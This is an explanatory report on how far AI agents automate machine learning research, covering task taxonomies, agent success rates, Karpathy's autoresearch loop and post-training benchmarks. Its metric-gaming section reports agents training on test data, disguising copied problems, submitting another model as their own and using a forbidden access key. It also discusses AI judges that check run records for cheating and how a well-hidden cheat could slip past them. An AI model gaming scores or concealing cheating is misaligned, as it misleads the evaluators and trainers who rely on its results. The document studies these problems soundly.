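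Owen's interviews were about time and included only eight people, so they can't provide a full list of the job's tasks. Denain, Kwon and Ho attempted such a list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. O\*NET is a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations down into tasks. It has an entry for computer research scientists, but the tasks listed are too vague for tracking automation. The first, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers almost anything an AI researcher does.

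Their own list has over sixty tasks in six categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployed systems, outside research |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

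The authors rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far they thought current AI automated it:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up.
- 2: AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI does large chunks under close direction.
- 4: AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves.
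- 5: AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

They call the ratings quite subjective and suggest that others replace them with better measurements. Anthropic has used a very similar definition of "leads". Infobae reports that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, and none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

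On Epoch's list, writing code falls mainly under Build, with some under Run, so most of the categories cover other work. But the number of tasks in a category doesn't show how much of the job it makes up, because Epoch split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at different times, and split more finely where judgement was involved. AI could therefore take over half the tasks on the list without taking over half the research.

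*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026) sorts the output of OpenAI researchers' agents into Epoch's categories. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, and code was still by far the largest, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. High-level planning made up a minimal share. But OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, which exaggerates the role of code. An agent may write 10,000 tokens of code for an experiment but need only one sentence to advise dropping it.

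Technical help was among the uses that grew notably, and OpenAI's researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the company's main internal channels for technical support. As far as the company knows, they hadn't moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams saw fewer researchers come to their office hours for help with experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

### What agents finish on their own

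OpenAI followed this on November 18 with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which gives success rates for agents on real assignments from its researchers. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents still failed at most tasks in both groups, but Owen's two optimists now look closer to the truth than his two pessimists, with nearly three years of their forecast remaining.

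The rates differ greatly by type of work. Some of the figures below come directly from OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives the figures for communication, analysis and research infrastructure, which cover August to October. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives those for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments.

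| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

These figures are estimates, because OpenAI did not grade every assignment by hand. The company said in September that it used an agentic classifier, an AI model that investigates each session and decides whether the agent succeeded. It also estimated how long a person would have needed, and it counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine. OpenAI updated the method for November, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. In the September data, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that counted as successes had involved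 at least one human intervention.

Leaving out uncertain cases can change the reported success rate a lot. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks, the classifier can't classify 20, and 37 of the other 80 succeed. The reported rate is 37/80, or 46%. The true rate would be 37% if the 20 unclassified tasks all failed and 57% if they all succeeded.

OpenAI warns that the choice of which tasks to delegate can also change the overall success rate. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of difficult coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of what researchers delegate, the overall rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 25% = 36%. If its share grows to half, the rate rises to 52.5%, even though the agents have not improved. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour monitoring task and a three-hour coding task are in the same group.

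Selection can also bias the measured rate downward. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks, which would lower the rate if the new tasks were harder than old ones of the same length. But researchers were also using agents more for monitoring and technical help, and agents do well at both. Selection probably doesn't explain all of the doubling, but nobody can work out from these totals how much the agents themselves improved. To measure that, OpenAI would have to give its old and new agents the same assignments.

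### Why some coding tasks score lowest

The two lowest rates in the table are for work that consists largely of writing code, while agents do much better at communication, so code is not simply the easy part of research.

Inference means running a trained model, and serving means delivering its answers to users. The code has to spread a model over many processors, keep them busy and return answers quickly while thousands of requests arrive at unpredictable times. A change can pass every test on one machine and still slow the system down under heavy load. One of Owen's researchers described a similar difficulty in code for graphics processors, where the programmer has to find a design that suits both the model and the hardware. Another said the worst bugs produce wrong results without raising an error.

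Training and evaluation environments are difficult for a different reason. An environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task, together with the rule that scores the attempt, such as the old bug and its tests in the training loop. An agent fixing a bug can check its work against existing tests, but an agent building an environment has to decide what the tests should be. The environment can run without errors and still reward the wrong thing, and there is usually no further test that would reveal this.

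Launching a training run may need very little new code, but the agent has to get the data, settings, machines and permissions all right at once, and a mistake may not show until hours later. Monitoring is a narrower task, in which the agent compares incoming numbers with those of a healthy run. It may also be easier because most runs go well, so a report that nothing is wrong will usually be correct.

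Task length could also explain part of the gap, since checking on a run is often quicker than changing a serving system. Scoring may explain another part, because a classifier may pass a mediocre summary of an experiment, whose flaws are less obvious than a crash in a serving program. If so, the 69% for communication partly reflects lenient grading. TechRadar also notes that assignments that seem finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

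The low scores fit a broader difference between tests and jobs. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. At work, tasks depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Reinforcement learning is also better suited to tasks like those in benchmarks, so an agent can become excellent at fixing isolated bugs and still struggle with a large codebase that many teams are changing at once.

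In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. On the benchmark of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Claude Mythos Preview reached 80% in early 2026 on tasks of about four hours, which is 15 times as long. Some of this gap comes from how tasks are timed, because METR times a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Naam's own figure for the gap is 33 times, because he compares OpenAI's agents with METR's results extrapolated to newer models. This compares models from closer dates, but it assumes that the benchmark trend continued.

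Code gives agents access to the work and companies a way to train them, but neither guarantees success. Agents do best on contained tasks where someone can quickly check the result. Much of machine learning research fits this description, including many of the small experiments, but some of its most important engineering does not.

### Company effort and data

Another explanation for why machine learning research is being automated early is that AI companies know this job better than any other, have the most data on it, and want to automate it first. On this view, the research is about as hard to automate as other remote work.

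*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that every company serious about leading in AI is trying to automate its own research, because success there speeds up everything else, while other jobs mainly bring in money. It says coding agents were "basically the only competent agents" of 2025 because the industry is small and can't pursue many priorities at once. The essay predicts that companies will automate AI research steadily, since they work on it all the time. A teacher or novelist would see slower progress at first, then a more abrupt change once the companies turn to other work.

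AI companies also hold data that nobody else has. A company can record how its researchers edit code, respond to failed runs and correct agents, and then train a model to imitate them. It also has the history of every change to its private code. To train a model to handle insurance claims in the same way, it would have to obtain records from insurers and hire people who can tell a good decision from a bad one. For its own research, the people who build the training tasks already know how to recognize a good answer.

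OpenAI's success rates suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Serving code is at the bottom of the table, even though AI companies understand it well, have plenty of internal data on it and badly want to improve it, since cheaper serving saves money on every answer. The companies presumably want good research ideas even more, yet OpenAI's staff credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind its recent models. Effort and data don't seem to be enough where results are hard to check.

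Mathematics also counts against this explanation. AI companies aren't in the business of pure mathematics and have no large private record of mathematicians at work, but their models have produced long proofs that a program can verify. Mathematics isn't a clean test, though, because the companies have put a lot of effort into it. The two explanations also overlap, since a company may put more effort into coding partly because tests make that effort more productive.

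To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test agents on work that is easy to automate but that AI companies have put little effort into. Some programming has good tests but has received little attention from these companies, such as the code that controls factory machines. If agents do as well there as on AI research tasks of the same length, the features of code explain most of the lead. If they do much worse, effort and data are the more likely explanation. Public code is scarce for some of these machines, so researchers should also compare programming languages that have equally good tests but very different amounts of published code.

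A better experiment would hold effort constant. A company could build the same number of training environments for AI research and for tax preparation, use the same amount of compute for each, and measure how much agents improve on real assignments not covered in training. The judges would have to be equally strict in both fields, or the comparison would have the same problem as the 69% figure for communication. Equal gains would suggest that AI research is ahead mainly because companies started with it.

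Testing an agent outside the company that trained it would also help. If an agent succeeded on half of the two-to-four-hour tasks at its own company but on a fifth of similar tasks at a university laboratory with unfamiliar code, the company's private data and familiar code would explain much of its success there. Similar success rates in both places would suggest that the agent's skill applies to machine learning research more generally.

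The essay's forecast gives a slower test that needs no experiment. If companies put comparable effort into automating accounting or legal work and agents catch up there within a year or two, machine learning research was ahead mostly because companies worked on it first. If agents still lag in those fields despite that effort, machine learning research is probably inherently easier to automate.

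## Short experiments and how quickly they report back

An agent that edits code learns whether an edit helped only when an experiment ends, which can take just a few minutes with a small model. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a program called autoresearch that takes advantage of these short experiments. It has a coding agent run one training experiment after another overnight, unsupervised.

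### The loop, step by step

Autoresearch needs three files, as the blogger adlrocha explains in *Auto-research*. One prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not touch it. Another is the training script, which the agent may change however it likes. The third holds a person's instructions in plain English, such as which ideas to explore. The loop then runs like this:

1. The agent reads the instructions, the training script and the results so far.
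2. It picks a change, such as a smaller batch or an extra layer, and edits the script.
3. The script trains a small language model for exactly five minutes.
4. The scoring code measures how well the model predicts held-out text.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
6. The agent starts again from the best version.

The score is a form of the loss called bits per byte:

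bits per byte = L / (b × ln 2)

Here L is the loss per token and b is the average number of bytes of text in a token. With a loss of 3.2 and 4.6 bytes per token, the score is about 1.00. A model that cuts text into longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token rises even if it predicts the text equally well. Dividing by b removes that difference. The agent can therefore change the model's design and still get a fair comparison, as Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* points out.

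The five-minute limit also rewards faster code, because a faster script gets through more text before time runs out.

Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). With these changes combined, a larger but still small model matched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, after 1.80 hours of training instead of 2.02, a cut of 11%. Skilled people had been tuning the code for months, but the agent found that they had left part of the model without regularization, a standard guard against overfitting. However, some gains from one session didn't recur in the next, and Karpathy warned that "these things are fragile", according to adlrocha.

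### How many trials fit in a day

One processor running five-minute trials back to back could complete 288 in a day. Ten processors could complete 2,880, but still in 288 successive rounds. Karpathy ran 700 trials in two days, more than the 576 one processor could complete, so he must have used several processors or shorter runs, or counted trials that ended early.

In practice there are gaps between runs. The program has to start up and score the model, and the agent has to read the result and write the next edit. Some edits also crash. With p processors, the number of valid trials in a day is

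N = p × (1 − f) × 1,440 / (r + s + a)

where r is the length of a run in minutes, s is the time for startup and scoring, a is the agent's own time and f is the share of trials that fail. If r = 5, s = 1, a = 2 and f = 0.2, one processor completes 0.8 × 1,440 / 8 = 144 valid trials a day, half the nominal number. (This slightly overstates the loss, since a crash often ends a run early.)

Users report a wide range of speeds. The website The New Guard ran 33 trials in about three hours on a consumer graphics card, a pace of 264 a day. HackerNoon's *I Let Karpathy's Autoresearch Agent Run Overnight* reports more than 40 trials in a night on an H100, an Nvidia data-center processor, compared with a nominal 100 or so. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran 37 in eight hours on a company project, or 111 a day. Those trials produced a model that scored 19% higher than one twice its size.

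Most changes that agents try don't help. The New Guard's agent kept 7 of its 33 changes, and the agent in one of Karpathy's sessions kept 15 of 83. An unattended agent can also waste a whole night. In *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating*, the chip company Cerebras describes an agent that was supposed to reduce memory use but switched to a different question and used twelve hours of compute on it.

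### Twelve hundred trials without a person

The most detailed record of such a loop is *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), by Ning, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. They gave teams of agents three tasks. Each agent had a specialty, such as the optimizer or the model's architecture, and all ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. People chose the tasks, specialties and starting code, but they did not pick experiments or repair failed ones after launch.

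| Task | Goal | Limits on each trial | Trials | Improvements | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Predict web text with a model that fits in 16 MB | 10 minutes to train and 10 to score, on eight H100s | 900 | 36 | Bits per byte down 0.81%, from 1.0810 to 1.0722 |
| NanoChat-D12 | Raise a small language model's score on a set of benchmarks | 90 minutes to train, on eight H100s | 200 | 5 | Score up 38.7%, from 0.1618 to 0.2244 |
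| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Train an image classifier faster | At least 96% accuracy | 97 | 4 | Time down 4.59%, from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 improved on the best result so far and 592 ran properly without improving on it. The other 560, or 47%, failed. Some crashed, while others exceeded the size or time limit or missed the required accuracy. In a separate test, one agent working alone on Parameter Golf used 32 of its 200 trials on variations of the same idea that crashed.

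That agent completed 2.26 trials an hour, or one every 27 minutes, although training and scoring could take no more than 20 minutes. Ten specialists completed 18.15 an hour, about 20% below ten times the single agent's rate, because they shared processors and waited in a queue.

Most of the gains came early. In Parameter Golf, the first 200 trials produced about 89% of the total improvement, and the next 700 produced the rest. In NanoChat-D12, the agents reached 0.2241 by trial 25, and the remaining 175 trials added only 0.0003. More trials of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

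The 38.7% gain in NanoChat-D12 may have come partly from training for longer. An agent noticed that most layers were using slow attention code and changed the attention pattern so that all 12 layers could use a faster routine. Later agents used the time saved for more training. By the end, the ratio of training text to model size had risen from 12 to 130. Unless the faster routine alone sped up training nearly elevenfold, the starting recipe had left much of its 90 minutes unused, and some of the gain came from using that time.

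Short experiments can still use a lot of computing. At the limits in the table, the 900 Parameter Golf trials could use up to 2,400 processor-hours in total, and so could the 200 NanoChat-D12 trials.

### Speed tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies use similar tasks to test their own models. In OpenAI's NanoGPT test, a model must cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy. In short runs on one processor, GPT-6.2 Astra cut the baseline training time by an average of 42.87%, according to its system card, OpenAI's November 2026 report on the model's capabilities and risks. GPT-6.2 Sol cut it by 14.59%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work.

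A model that cuts training time by a fraction c makes training 1/(1 − c) times as fast, which is 1.75 times for Astra and 1.17 times for Sol. The blogger thezvi calls the NanoGPT result "a huge jump". OpenAI concluded that Astra is its first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and that Sol does not meet it. OpenAI ran four other tests in this category, including one on finding out why research experiments had failed. Thezvi doubts that the tests give a good picture by themselves, but thinks they are adequate when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

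Anthropic also asks its models to speed up code that trains a small model. It reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, and that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Speed-ups multiply, so a 52-fold speed-up equals about 2.85 successive fourfold gains (log 52 / log 4). If each gain took as long as the first, a person would need 11 to 23 hours. Later gains are usually harder, so the real figure is probably higher.

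Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up and OpenAI's 1.75-fold speed-up are not comparable, because a speed-up depends on how slow the original code was. Code that can be made 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient. Karpathy's agent started from well-tuned code and made training about 1.12 times as fast. AI companies' code for their main models is presumably closer to Karpathy's, so a 52-fold gain on Anthropic's test doesn't mean a 52-fold gain in the company's work.

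### Questions that fit, and questions that don't

The loop works when a short run can produce a score that ranks the options the same way as in the setting that matters. Many questions about training recipes meet this condition, including the choice of optimizer, batch size and number of layers. Speeding up low-level code suits the loop even better, because the agent can often confirm within seconds that a new version gives the same output and runs faster. Lütke sped up ordinary software this way too, and Willison, writing about that work, observes that "make it faster" becomes a usable instruction once the agent has a script that measures speed.

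Experiments on data mixtures, the proportions of web pages, books and code in the training text, need more care. An agent can train the same small model on each mixture and compare the losses, but which mixture gets the lowest loss depends on the held-out text. If that text is all news, a mixture with extra code will look worse, even if the company wants a model that can program.

Some safety research also gets quick results from short experiments. Anthropic had nine agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak one and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical where a program can grade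 the outcome, and that designing the test is becoming the hard part.

Five-minute runs miss effects that appear late in training. Suppose recipe A reaches a loss of 3.5 after five minutes and levels off at 3.0, while recipe B reaches 3.6 after five minutes and levels off at 2.9. The loop will keep A, although B is better for a long run. The New Guard found that on its smaller processor, the number of training steps mattered more than the size of the model, so it used a model with 11.5 million parameters instead of the usual 50.3 million. The smaller model was a good choice for five minutes of training but would be a poor one for a month. A five-minute run also can't show whether training will become unstable in its third week.

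Other effects appear only in large models, or only once people use a model, such as any tendency to rely on its wrong answers. These effects take longer to study.

Karpathy expects the leading companies to have many agents tune small models and then test the best ideas on larger and larger ones. This only helps with ideas that look good on small models.

### Research or parameter search

Some critics say autoresearch has little to do with research. Researchers have long used AutoML methods, which automatically try different settings and model designs. In an online discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), one commenter said the trend mostly reinvents hyperparameter tuning, the search for good values of settings such as the learning rate.

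A lot of evidence supports this view. The changes that worked for The New Guard were mainly to learning rates and the model's width. The largest gain in one of Karpathy's sessions came from halving the batch size. Karpathy conceded in the discussion that the agent tends toward something like tuning unless its instructions are more specific. Ning and colleagues say that their agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The agents' gains also flattened quickly, as one would expect from a search that uses up the easy improvements near its starting point. In every case, a person had already chosen the question, the score and the time limit.

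Karpathy replies that older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet. A conventional tuner picks from options a person listed in advance. The attention change in NanoChat-D12 illustrates the difference, since the agent first had to work out why training was slow. By a strict count, 157 of the 1,197 trials changed the architecture, and some of the others also rewrote parts of the program.

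Ning and colleagues also tested whether the agents learned from earlier trials. With access to the record, the agents made 16 improvements in 200 Parameter Golf trials. Without it, they made 3, and none in the last 125 trials. So the agents did learn from earlier trials, but some of what they learned was simply to stay within the time limit for scoring, which the best version was already close to. Without the record, 61.5% of trials exceeded that limit, compared with 19% when the agents had it.

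Researchers also want to know why a method works, which is hard to learn from a loop that keeps or discards whole edits. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points to changes that depend on each other. For example, if the starting loss is 3.30, a new data representation alone might leave it there, a new training objective that relies on that representation might raise it to 3.32 on its own, and the two together might lower it to 3.25. An agent that tries one change at a time will discard both. If it tries them together, it will keep them, but the score won't show what each contributed.

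DAGLoop handles this by planning ablations, experiments that compare a method with and without one of its parts. It tests the objective with the representation already in place, so it compares 3.30 with 3.25, and it judges the representation by whether it provides what the objective requires. On 36 programming and model development tasks, DAGLoop averaged 0.646, while another agent system using the same language model averaged 0.583. DAGLoop also has a second agent that reviews the experimental plans, so the ablations may not account for the whole difference.

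These agents do more than a conventional tuner, but only part of a researcher's job. Like the agents, the researcher in the learning-rate example spent most of her project trying settings and comparing losses. It is harder to say how much agents add over older methods, because Ning and colleagues compared their agents only with other arrangements of agents. A better test would give a conventional tuner the same starting code and compute, and count the hours a person spends listing the options the tuner may try.

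## Scoring results, and how scores mislead

Karpathy's agent could run 700 experiments unsupervised because a program scored each one. If a person had needed ten minutes to judge each result, the judging would have taken 117 hours, more than twice as long as the two-day session. With a fast automatic scorer, an agent can try many things and keep what works, and a company can train better agents by using the scores as rewards.

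### Searching and training with a verifier

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Checking can also be the harder part. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

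Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of speeding up a piece of code each time it tries. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 95% for 300 attempts. But a person or program has to check the attempts to find one that worked. If each attempt takes a minute and each check takes a second, running and checking all 300 takes about 305 minutes, compared with 305 hours if an engineer needs an hour for each check.

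Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches this way over computer programs, and Wei calls it a clever form of guess-and-check. One kind of problem it has worked on is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. The search goes roughly like this:

1. A language model reads programs that have scored well and writes altered versions.
2. An automatic evaluator runs each new program and rejects it if the small hexagons overlap or stick out.
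3. For the valid programs, the evaluator measures the outer hexagon. A smaller one gets a better score.
4. The best programs go back to the language model, and the rest drop out.

The language model can be wrong nearly every time, because the evaluator discards its mistakes.

During training, the verifier supplies the reward r in a loop like the one for bug fixes. In principle, a model can practice on any task that a program can score. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) applies this to machine learning research itself by training agents to automate post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

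Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- a computer can check many solutions at once;
- the score closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he adds that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would struggle to become popular. That weakens his evidence, because few of the benchmarks test AI on tasks that are hard to score.

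A five-minute training run meets these conditions fairly well, though it may not meet the fourth. Researchers agree that a lower loss is better, and the loss ranks the candidates. But each check takes minutes instead of seconds, and running many at once requires many processors.

That doubt mostly doesn't apply to AlphaEvolve, because a good packing of hexagons is what its users want. Wei observes that it can "overfit" to a single problem without harm. Overfitting is a problem for a machine learning researcher, because she wants a recipe that also works on other text, on larger models and for real users, and her score covers only a small sample of those cases.

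### Tests of agents as researchers

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for testing agents on machine learning research. OpenAI's MLE-bench uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. The best agent at launch earned at least a bronze medal in about 17% of them, and later systems did so in up to 47%. METR's RE-Bench compared agents with human experts on open-ended research engineering. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Researchers have since added RE-Bench to a larger set of tasks used to estimate the length of task an agent can complete.

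*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that gives agents a larger part of the job. For each task, the agent got a small base model, one target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 processor. It got no starter code or training data, but it could search the internet. Pairing four base models with seven benchmarks gave 28 tasks.

In one of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming ability. It found a dataset, wrote a training script and added a filter to keep test problems out. Its first run would have taken almost 15 hours and hit a time limit after nearly six. The agent cut the data to a tenth, tried again and fixed a problem with a missing file. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, the model's score had risen from 0% to 37.3%.

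The benchmark's overall score is a weighted average, in which each target has a weight proportional to 1/(official score − base score). The official score belongs to the version of the model that its own developer post-trained. This keeps targets with large possible gains from dominating. A convenient way to read the totals is as the share of the gap that an agent closed:

share closed = (agent − base) / (official − base)

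The later results below come from *TrainExplorer* (2026). The paper presents a system that takes ideas from over 300 research papers and then changes one part of the training procedure at a time.

| What did the post-training | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 36% |
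| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer, using GLM-5.2 | 39.0 | 72% |
| The models' developers | 51.1 | 100% |

The early gains were easier to achieve than they look, because base models often get an answer right but write it in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their score from 7.5 to 18.1, about two thirds of the gain that Opus 4.6 achieved. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach the 30s mainly by teaching format, and thought further progress would need better methods. The newest results are past that point. Agents also have an advantage over the developers because they train a model for one benchmark at a time, while developers need a model that is good at everything.

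*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that advantage. Its agents were not told which benchmarks would count. In a six-day experiment starting on September 29, 2026, ten agents, each running on a different leading model, post-trained the same 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA. Each agent had 1,000 processor-hours and $300 to pay for the model it ran on.

All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap to NVIDIA's assistant across 12 benchmarks. The other nine closed between 32% and 57%. In a blind comparison, website visitors preferred NVIDIA's assistant to Astra's, with a rating of 1,182 to 1,161, but the two were level after a statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers. NVIDIA's model had its step-by-step reasoning switched off, which made it easier to match. Each agent ran only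 once, so another run could have ranked them differently.

Benchmark results only partly matched visitors' judgments. The model with the highest score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, ranked eighth of ten with visitors. It sometimes reasoned at such length that it ran out of room for an answer. Some agents also relied on poor measures of their own. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, with 981 processor-hours unused, because its model had answered 59 of the agent's 60 test questions correctly. That model closed 41% of the gap on the organizers' benchmarks.

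### Metric gaming

Gemini earned its score honestly, but the score measured something narrow. An agent can also raise a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, and the PostTrainBench agents did this in several ways. Some trained their models on the test questions. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it must not use an OpenAI access key to generate training data but used one hours later, possibly because the rule had dropped out of its working memory.

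An evaluator who catches an agent cheating still has to decide how to count the attempt. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR estimated the horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

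As with the tasks that OpenAI's classifier couldn't settle, the result depends on whether the doubtful attempts count as failures, count as successes or are excluded. None of these choices is clearly right, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

It is unclear whether cheating increases as agents improve. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating rates on five benchmarks generally rose from one model release to the next, but it treats this as descriptive because the rates also depend on the loopholes in each task. Rank and colleagues suspect a link with capability because Opus 4.6 had both the best score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score, 21.6, and no violations.

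One remedy is to have another AI model read the record of each run. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) tested such a judge on 90 PostTrainBench runs that already had rulings on cheating. The judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the benchmark's auditors had found cheating. It missed the other because the record didn't include the script that prepared the training data. Reading every record is expensive, the records must be complete, and an agent that hides its cheating well could still escape detection.

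Organizers can also remove the opportunity to cheat. In RSI Arena, the access keys stayed on a separate machine, and an agent could submit a model only if a completed job on the cluster had produced it. Huang and colleagues found no cases of training on test sets. But the submission rule also excluded honest work. One agent could not submit its best model because it had canceled the job that trained the model.

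*BAITBENCH* (2026) suggests that agents cheat less when their instructions lead them through a scientific process, such as logging each experiment, than when the instructions list what not to do. This is still a hypothesis from preliminary runs.

Cheating does more damage in training than in testing, because a company that doesn't notice it will reward it, which trains its agents to cheat.

### Faulty tests

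A score can also be wrong when the agent has behaved properly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, and an agent passes if its fix satisfies the project's tests. The best models solved about 20% when the benchmark appeared in 2024. By early 2026 several solved more than 85%, according to *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026).

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its models often failed them. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other 362, which the models failed less often, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the benchmark. An agent that fixed every bug correctly, but never in the form those tests expected, would have scored about 84%. Scores above 85% are therefore hard to interpret, especially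 because OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

Sometimes it isn't obvious whether the test or the model is at fault for a low score. One RSI Arena benchmark asked science questions and required a last line that began with "Answer:". The model trained by Step 5 Preview left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. It probably knew much more science than that score suggests. But the question asked for that line, and a program that relies on the model's output would have failed too.

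Experts have to read the tests and try several correct solutions on each to find the faulty ones. If two engineers spent an hour each on every SWE-bench problem, the review would take 1,000 hours. Scores on the corrected tests also can't be compared with older scores unless somebody runs the older models again.

### Leaked test data

Test questions can end up in a model's training data without any intent to cheat, and the model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. One popular benchmark for function calling, which means issuing correct commands to other software, has a part labeled "train" that contains the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly used it as training data, apparently by accident. Opus 4.6 used a public programming dataset that contained problems derived from test questions.

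*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares ordinary scores with scores under a stricter "Anti-Hack" check. On HumanEval, an old set of short programming problems, one base model's score fell from 100% to 3.66%, and another's from 98.78% to 25.76%. The low scores can't reflect the models' real programming ability either, because the first model still scored 78.66% under the stricter check on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems with more tests. On many of the other benchmarks, the check changed scores by less than a point.

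Agents can filter their own training data. In RSI Arena, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro removed about 206,000 rows after comparing its data with benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra twice found test questions in its data and restarted training from the base model. Both agents lost time and data by doing this. A filter that looks for matching text can also miss reworded questions.

A more reliable remedy is to use questions written after the model's training data was collected. Because somebody has to keep writing them, these tests tend to be small. AIME 2026 has 30 questions. For a model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. Replacing a large leaked test with a small new one therefore removes the error from leakage but increases the random error.

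### Selection from noise

Two training runs with the same recipe give slightly different scores, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. This variation matters a great deal when an agent tries a hundred recipes and keeps the one with the highest score, since that score may be partly luck. It matters much less when a researcher compares two recipes with very different results.

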